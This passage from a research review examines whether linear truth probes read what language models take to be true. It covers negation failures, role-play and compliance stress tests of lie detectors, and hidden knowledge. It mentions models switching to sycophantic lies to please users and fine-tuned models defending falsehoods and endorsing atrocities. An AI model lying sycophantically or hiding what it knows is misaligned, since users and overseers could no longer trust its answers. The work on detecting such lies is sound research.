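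Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order of learning in small transformers of a more ordinary design, trained on sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The models first memorised the facts. Later, their final layer separated true from false almost perfectly, and they gave the memorised answer less probability in false pairs. This extends the result to English sentences, but the researchers had built the clustering into the data. They also trained on one kind of fact at a time, so we don't know whether a direction learned from languages would have worked for birthplaces.

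### Llama and Pythia

Tests on pretrained models avoid the artificial training data, but they can't isolate the cause as well. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about the languages people speak. The correct completion was about four and a half times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, a difference of 2.2 bits. They then computed the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, and added three times that difference to the activations at layer 11. This tended to make the correct completion more likely, even after false sentences.

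The hypothesis predicts both results, but a model that had only learned to continue the pattern in its prompt would also become less accurate after false examples. The steering result also covers only one kind of fact. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) find in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions vary with the layer, the task and the instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the most general directions may have no causal effect on whether the output is truthful.

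Ravfogel and colleagues tracked how the signal develops during training on web text. They tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on factual statements that followed either true or false ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra entropy after false context | AUROC of truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
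| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the truth signal grew while the model was still memorising facts, rather than jumping after a long delay, perhaps because, unlike the toy model's, its training kept introducing new ones. After step 80,000 the memorisation rate rose only slowly while the gap in uncertainty continued to widen, which loosely resembles a second phase. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. The one-layer circuit shows that prediction can produce a truth direction, but it probably does not describe how large models do it.

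### Inferring who is writing

In an earlier paper, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model infers what kind of speaker produced a text and continues it as that kind of speaker would. They use "persona" for whatever a group of similar speakers has in common. A health agency and a broadcaster write about different things, but they may share a formal style and agree on many facts, which would let a model connect truthful text on one subject with truthful text on another.

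Prediction also gives a model an incentive to infer a speaker's values and style. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that these persist across documents, so inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to both real and fictional characters in *The Persona Selection Model*. To continue a forum discussion well, for instance, a model needs some representation of the participants' goals and dispositions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely this idea accounts for the behaviour of AI assistants.

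Joshi and colleagues tested their version on Alpaca, an early assistant model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. A linear probe on the model's activations for the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%. This is only modestly better than guessing, but it means that the activations contain some information about the answer's truthfulness before the model starts writing. The wording of a question may indicate what sort of person is asking, and so what sort of answer usually follows.

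They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to most of the questions and tested it on the others, which were about unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help. The training could hardly have taught the facts needed for the test, so it seems to have activated a general tendency that the model already had. However, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can often be right just by answering "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect there, lowering truthfulness to 31%.

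The cleanest evidence comes from a small transformer trained on artificial arithmetic, which consistently extended truthfulness to new cases only when a pattern connected the truthful speakers. Every operator has a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation begins with a token that names its speaker. In one version, some speakers mostly use the true meanings and others mostly use the false ones, whatever the operator. The model trained on these equations extended a speaker's habit to an operator it had never seen that speaker use. In another version, each of the main speakers is truthful about a different selection of operators. The model had still seen the true result of every operator, but it showed no consistent tendency to extend truthfulness, and it gave false answers for the new speaker who had been most truthful.

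The model also computed both answers before giving one. Just before the result, one probe recovered the true answer at least about 92% of the time for each of four test speakers, and another recovered the false answer at least 79% of the time. Control probes for unrelated operations reached at most 48% and 25%. For the least truthful speaker, the first probe still recovered the true answer 93% of the time, even though the model favoured the false one. In this small setting, the model has both an accurate internal answer and an untruthful output because it predicts its training data well.

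### Style, source or fact-checking

The two explanations differ in the cues they rely on. Joshi and colleagues' small model can identify a speaker by name, and real models might use style. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world has no such cues, so the model has to compare a statement with what it has memorised. Real text offers both speaker cues and facts to memorise, and one can reinforce the other. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on statements that carried one of two random tags, one marking reliable sources and the other unreliable ones. The models later absorbed new statements more readily when they carried the reliable tag, although nobody had told the models what the tags meant.

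The cues may develop at different speeds. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make a model's output evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. In OLMo-3 7B, these directions began to form within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour remained weak to the end. Pythia's truth signal took much longer to develop. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but a model would probably learn to recognise hostility before it has learned enough facts to recognise an error.

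Newer evidence suggests that the speaker also affects which statements a model represents as true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI starts describing itself as conscious. The probe's scores reversed on questions about that topic but hardly changed on basic science. In a scripted argument between two AIs, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, where the pretence is explicit, changed the scores much less.

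This fits the persona account better than it fits the one-layer circuit. In the circuit, a false context makes the model less confident of the truth but doesn't make it treat a falsehood as true. The direction in Gemma seems to mark, at least partly, what the current speaker would assert.

### True means frequent

The toy world's biggest limitation is that it defines a subject's "true" attribute as the one that follows it most often in training. If most passages about broken mirrors repeat the superstition, the same mechanism would store the superstition as the remembered attribute. An accurate denial would not match it, so the model would treat a correct passage as if it were false.

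Clustering could correct some of these mistakes. If people who repeat the superstition also make other claims that most texts contradict, a model could learn from those claims that such writers are unreliable and, on the persona account, apply that to what they say about mirrors. In the experiment with invented newspapers, agreement between texts about some people changed which source a model followed about others, which suggests that models can do this. But it works only for misconceptions that tend to appear alongside less popular errors. If careful writers share a misconception, the surrounding text won't help a model identify it as false.

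The toy world also leaves out the logical connections between facts. If one text puts a town in France and another puts it in Italy, a model could detect the conflict without knowing which claim is more common. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this omission and say that a truth signal can probably arise in other ways too.

Finally, their false attributes are random. If the false sequences followed a coherent false rule instead, recognising them would still save H2(ρ) bits, but the true and false rules would affect the loss in the same way, apart from how common each one is. This is already the case in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic, because they chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. A researcher who knows the right answers could still train a probe on a model trained on such data and find a truth direction, but the model would have learned it as the difference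 between two groups of writers.

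## Do truth probes read what the model takes to be true?

A probe may detect truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as a difference between two groups of writers. Researchers check which by testing the probe on statements for which the two would produce different results. Early probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Newer ones handle those and several harder cases, but it is still unclear how well they separate truth from what most people, or most experts, write.

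### Probes with and without labels

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested each network on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes classified 69–97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

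They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had been right on 81–83% of the scientific facts were right on only 37–41% of the negated versions. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes did respond to it, but not correctly. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

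Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, so 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, but only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model they tested that has the same basic design as today's chatbots.

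Levinstein and Herrmann got the probe's loss close to zero on LLaMA 30B, but its accuracy was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers they tried, the probe had learned only which sentence in each pair contained the "not". It gave the affirmative sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and the negated ones at most 0.04.

Better data might prevent that particular mistake, but the loss can't distinguish truth from other yes-or-no features. For example, a probe could give a statement a probability of 1 and its negation 0 if the statement is about Europe, and do the reverse if it isn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, and the same is true for any other yes-or-no feature. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a theorem of this kind, and Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that unsupervised methods find whatever feature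 is most prominent in the activations.

### Two directions instead of one

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to labelled statements, and reported that a single direction separated true from false across several subjects. But the best direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the best one for negated statements about cities. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

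t × G + t × s × P

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum, G + P. If G and P are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is t × (|G|² − |P|²). The probe therefore works on negations if G is the longer of the two and gets them backwards if P is. Training on both kinds of sentence lets a probe use G alone, which is how Bürger and colleagues reached the 94% accuracy mentioned earlier. They also report 95% accuracy in detecting more complex lies.

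Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes as a statement passes through the model. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning the probes ranked almost every falsehood above almost every truth. Their performance on negated statements recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers G explained more than P.

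One plausible reading is that the early layers represent whether a sentence's main words belong together. "Paris" and "Australia" don't, so "The city of Paris is not in Australia" would look false in those layers and true only after later layers apply the "not". A probe on an early layer could therefore score perfectly on affirmative statements while measuring word association.

### Truths the model has to work out

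Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require several steps rather than simple recall, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on single facts at layer 25 transferred well to negations and to two facts joined by "and", but poorly to counting. Training on lists of only two cities, which a model can check one by one without keeping count, hardly helped. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the answer, but in a direction that the other probes missed.

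Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two and even worse on sums with three, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The researchers didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. In the hardest cases, an 8-billion-parameter model may not have computed the answer by the end of the statement, in which case no probe could have found it.

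The truth direction also depends on what the model has been asked to do. Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a simple fact produced a direction nearly at right angles to the original.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues took a broader approach in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
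- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, in which the model's reply labels a described action as wrong or not wrong

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truths.

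The same probes failed on sycophantic lies. To collect these, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The model switched to the user's preferred answer about 8.5% of the time, and these switches counted as lies. In the matching honest cases, the biography and question were the same, but the user preferred the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 at telling the two apart, barely above chance.

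They scored about the same on a second set, which is harder to interpret. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked plain truth would therefore have scored close to 0, and one that tracked cooperation with the user would have scored close to 1. A result near 0.5 suggests that the instruction to pretend disrupted the signal altogether. Probes trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. The reversed labels explain why the score is below 0.5, but a clean reversal would have produced a score much closer to 0.

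When the researchers trained one probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it. The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probe has 8,192 weights, one for each number in the activation, and was tested on examples from the same sets it was trained on. The direction it found also can't be plain truth, because of the reversed labels. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of narrower ones. They found some narrower directions by removing the general ones and training new probes. These were accurate on their own kind of truth and close to chance on the rest, which is why the title refers to a "spectrum".

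Their most useful finding may be about how to compare two probes. Researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. But activations vary along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions to any great extent, and disagreement along the others makes no practical difference. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison of two probes a and b by Σ, the covariance of the activations:

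aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted almost perfectly how well probes transferred (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). Two truth directions can therefore be nearly at right angles and still rank most statements the same way, so reports of "orthogonal" truth directions don't by themselves show that the probes disagree.

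Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In the Qwen models, the fall appeared only when the researchers restricted the probe's weights more strongly. Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, so a probe validated on a base model may miss some of the chat model's false statements.

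### When a direction counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means that it is mostly right about things the model should know. *Coherence* means that it is consistent across logically related statements and paraphrases, so a model that represents "seven is larger than two" as true also represents "two is smaller than seven" as true. *Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in the way one relies on a belief.

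Directions from the middle layers do well on accuracy, at least for simple facts, and reasonably well on coherence now that probes can handle negation. They partly meet the uniformity requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical matter, because a model that tracked truth differently for every subject might still have beliefs that we would have trouble finding.

Use by the model is the hardest to establish. Belinkov pointed out that a probe can find information that the model doesn't rely on. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't what the uncle believes.

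Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses their truth direction by asking it whether a statement was true and shifting its activations along that direction. The probabilities of "True" and "False" changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the direction matters when the model judges statements, but weaker evidence that it matters when the model simply answers a question.

Ying and colleagues tested that second case on Llama 8B, with 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the probability the model gave the correct answer to the probability it gave an incorrect answer of the same type. Steering with most of the directions specific to one kind of truth increased this ratio, by about 5% on average. Steering with the general direction, which detected the most kinds of falsehood, reduced it by about 7%. The effects were smallest where the model had initially favoured the wrong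 answer, so steering mostly strengthened answers that were already right. All the questions were factual, which gave the specific directions an advantage, since the general one also reflects sycophancy.

### Compliance and role-play

Assistants usually follow instructions, and usually give true answers, so a probe can easily confuse the two. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it:

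- *Likelihood:* the prompt contains wrong answers to earlier questions and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- *Persona belief:* the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- *Compliance:* the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, "[11]".

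In another test, the model plays one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers place a true and a false answer after the same character description, so a probe can't use the description to tell the answers apart.

They evaluated eight earlier kinds of probe, and each failed at least one of the first three tests. The table gives the AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for two versions of the simple truth probe and for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

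| Training data for the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Fact-denying characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Statements in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Also answers that conflict with instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the compliance test, a probe trained only on whether statements are true nearly always scored an incorrect sum in the requested brackets above a correct sum in the wrong brackets. The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to answer falsely, which partly explains its success on the likelihood and compliance tests. That training doesn't explain its high score on the character test, which suggests that a model still represents the truth while playing a character who denies it.

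A probe that passes these tests may still fail the next one. One of the earlier methods is to ask the model "Did you lie?" and apply a probe to its reply. In Gemma 4 31B, this method was nearly perfect on the first three tests but scored 0.17 on the fact-denying characters. Cooney (2026), who developed the method, concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

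Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used historical figures instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of someone like Darwin, then tested it on false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On the probe's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. The model's behaviour was consistent with the probe scores. When challenged, it defended just 14% of the old beliefs, compared with 65% of claims that were accepted then and are still true. It was also more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, doing so 27% of the time for scores one standard deviation above the mean and about 7% for scores one below. The link is modest, but it suggests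 that the probe measures something relevant to how the model behaves.

Other training changed the probe's scores much more. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which makes models behave harmfully far outside medicine, raised the scores by 0.28 for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. The fine-tuned model defended 56% of the false statements in the test and reasoned from them 82% of the time. By both measures, it had come closer to treating the falsehoods as true.

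### Truth or consensus

None of these tests shows whether the probes track truth or what reliable text says. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the model ordinarily gets wrong, so in their data its usual answer is always the true one. Sturgeon and colleagues' study offers a partial comparison because it includes false beliefs that were once widely held. These scored about the same as false statements on the same topics that nobody believed at the time, so past popularity doesn't make a falsehood score as true. But modern writers mostly reject old beliefs such as the aether, so a probe that tracked present-day opinion would give the same result.

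A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect common belief, because researchers can only label statements whose truth value they are sure of, and informed people mostly agree on those. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit such data as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If that statement is labelled true, a probe for common belief fits the label better than a probe for truth does. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, such a probe would be a reporter that acts as a human simulator.

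Probes trained on geography and science classify the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring as true, although it is true only according to a book. At least for fiction, then, the direction these probes share must represent something like agreement with the relevant account.

Questions about common misconceptions should provide a better test, because the popular answer is wrong. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, come closest to running this test. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. For a new question, they chose the answer whose activation lay furthest along that direction. They compared this method with choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability per token.

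On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, a direction learned from school science questions raised accuracy in three small models by 5 to 13 percentage points, to only about 36–52%. A direction learned from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy across five models by 38 to 52 points, to 72–81%.

The science direction's weak transfer would be expected if it partly tracked familiarity, since the familiar answer is usually right in school science but is often a misconception in TruthfulQA. It can't have tracked familiarity alone, because it would then be unlikely to have beaten the model's own probabilities. The second direction's much larger gain may reflect a style of answering, because many of the right answers in TruthfulQA are denials or cautious replies, and 50 examples may be enough to learn that style. The gain therefore doesn't show that models represent misconceptions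 as false. Armstrong and colleagues describe this second direction as one of "calibrated truthfulness", which separates measured answers from overconfident ones. They also report that the science and TruthfulQA directions are nearly at right angles in most of their models, but they used ordinary cosine similarity, which can miss real agreement.

Arithmetic provides a different kind of test. Few of the millions of expressions like (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 can have appeared in any training text, but a model can still judge them. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model to judge correctness, a probe trained on such two-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96. A probe that works on both can't depend on how often people have made each claim. It could still be detecting whether a statement matches the answer the model would give, which it learned from text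 for cities and calculates for sums.

If truth probes detect what the model takes to be true, they measure something close to belief in the ordinary sense. Such a belief can be false, as it would be if the model had absorbed the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

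## How often do models hold an answer they do not give?

A truth probe is most informative when its result differs from the model's answer. Such differences are common on hard factual questions, and the probe tends to be right more often than the output. This could mean that models hold a good deal of knowledge they never express, although some of it may not be knowledge, and some is already in the output probabilities, where a different threshold or prompt can bring it out.

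### Knowledge as ranking

Asking a model a question once is a poor test of what it knows, because the answer may depend on the wording or on a chance sample. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead look at how well a scoring method ranks many candidate answers to the same question. For each question they compute

K = the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score

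Suppose a question has one right answer and four plausible wrong ones, which makes four right-wrong pairs. If the model's output probabilities rank the right answer above two of the wrong ones, K is 0.5. If a probe ranks it above all four, K is 1.

K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. This matters because a probe can often identify wrong answers just by detecting the model's uncertainty. Such a probe would separate hard questions from easy ones, but it wouldn't help pick the right answer to a hard question.

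Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge if some method that uses its activations has a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities. They could not test every output-based method, so they tested three: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A better output-based method could therefore shrink any gap they found.

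### A thousand attempts

The researchers tested the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse was, which company made a product, which record label an artist belonged to, or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Their internal method was a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

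The probe had a higher K than all three output-based methods for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 40% of the best output-based score (for example, 0.7 for the probe against 0.5). It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the output-based methods, so these models are evidently better at judging answers than at producing them. Llama's gap was small because P(True) did especially well on that model.

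One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. There were two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

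However, a perfect K can come from a rather weak signal. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, only just above "BMW Group" at 0.065. With a cut-off of 0.5 for accepting answers, it would have rejected all of them.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in about one in six cases, or 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

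Luck could explain some of these cases. A random ranking would put the correct answer first about 2% of the time if there were 50 different wrong answers, but more often if there were only a few. The added answer also came from a database while the others came from the model, so a probe might respond to a difference in form. Adding a wrong answer from the same database would be a good check.

If the 9% does reflect knowledge, sampling rarely brings it out. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the sets of samples that lacked it, the same method reached 32.0%.

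### One misplaced threshold

A model can give wrong answers even though its output probabilities contain the right ones. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme example in Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed logically from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half were made invalid by a single change, such as a reversed claim. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on types of argument it hadn't seen in training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

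Most of what the probe found was already in the model's output logits, so the model has less hidden knowledge than it appears to have from the probe alone. Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and it was above zero for every conclusion. But the margin tended to be higher for the valid conclusions, and it separated them from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89.

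Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4 and 3.5, and two invalid ones have 2.5 and 2. The model answers YES to all four with the threshold at zero, but gets all four right if the threshold is moved to 3. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of their 30 types of argument and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each type. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They got the same result without labels by setting the threshold at the median margin, although this relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples centred the margins on zero and mostly preserved their order.

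In larger models the margin nearly caught up with the probe.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model answered worse than the 4B model because 113 of the 8B model's answers contained neither YES nor NO. Its margin was fine, and the probe improved on it by only 0.008.

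At least in this family of models, the misplaced threshold comes from pretraining and disappears with size. The smallest model's base version also answered YES to nearly everything, so post-training did not cause the problem by making the model too agreeable. The 4B base model was right 91.4% of the time with no correction.

This doesn't refute the result on factual questions, though. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced threshold can't have produced the 40% gap. Adding 3 to every margin, for example, would change many of a model's answers but leave K the same. The comparable figures from the logic test are the differences between the probe and the margin, 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest. Those are much smaller than 40%, but the tasks are also very different, since a logic problem contains everything the model needs to solve it, while the maker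 of an obscure bus has to come from the model's parameters.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues propose using the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealment | near 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
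| Absence | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | neither of these |

The logic test mostly shows miscalibration. In a test for the other kinds of failure, the smallest model read a description of an ant's moves on a grid and had to judge whether the ant ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct one for some other path, so the model couldn't reject any of them as implausible. With four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance (0.5), so the model had almost no knowledge of the answer to conceal. With two or three moves, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe. This is a modest example of concealment, in which the model has partly worked out the answer but its output doesn't reflect much of what it worked out.

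Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report something similar on ordinary multiple-choice tests. They found that the part of a model's activations that carries the correct answer differs from the part that determines its choice. Aligning the two while the model was running reduced the gap between the answers it held and the answers it gave. Villuri and colleagues ask how much of such a gap one could close using the output alone.

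When the 4B model had to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed, so neither a threshold nor a probe is the obvious remedy in this case.

### Cues in the answer itself

All of these comparisons assume that the probe has found knowledge. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how people use them, and the assumption failed there. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. For a 4B model under strict marking, the AUROC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe. The models failed mostly by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone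 could see were wrong.

The way researchers mark answers can also inflate a probe's score. If they count an answer as correct when it contains certain keywords, the mark depends partly on the answer's length and wording, and a probe can learn to predict the mark from those.

Other tests have the same weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) identifies the true answers in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, using six features based on negation, hedging and length. These features reach an AUROC of 0.715, which falls to 0.641 without the count of negations. This makes it more likely that a direction learned from TruthfulQA partly reflects whether an answer contains negations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often detects errors as well as more sophisticated methods, because wrong answers tend to be longer.

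Even with the premises removed from the logic problems, a probe could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.82, presumably because many of the altered sentences sounded odd. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. So the model used the premises, but the headline figure of 0.96 overstates how much.

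The answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study were short names, which leave less room for such cues. But a probe's prediction about a name may still not depend on the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They then blocked information from flowing from the question's key words to the rest of the text. They call an answer "question-anchored" if this changed the probe's prediction and "answer-anchored" if it did not. For answer-anchored answers, the prediction hardly changed even when they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone.

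A score that doesn't depend on the question can't show that the model knows the fact. The answer "Columbia" would get the same score for the capital of South Carolina, where it is right, and for the capital of Georgia, where it is wrong. At most, the score reflects a property that correct answers tend to have, such as how fluently the model produced them.

Luo and colleagues found that models answered question-anchored cases more accurately and that these were mostly about well-known subjects, while answer-anchored cases were more often about obscure ones. This is a problem for the evidence of hidden knowledge because the questions in the 1,000-sample experiment were also mostly obscure, and the models got only about a fifth of them right. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't fully solve this, since a probe could favour one author's name over another's regardless of the book. Repeating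 the ranking with the questions swapped would show how much of the probe's advantage depends on the question.

### Guesses and confident mistakes

If models often held the right answer while giving a wrong one, we should see many cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They call this pattern "deception", but don't mean that the model intends to deceive anyone.

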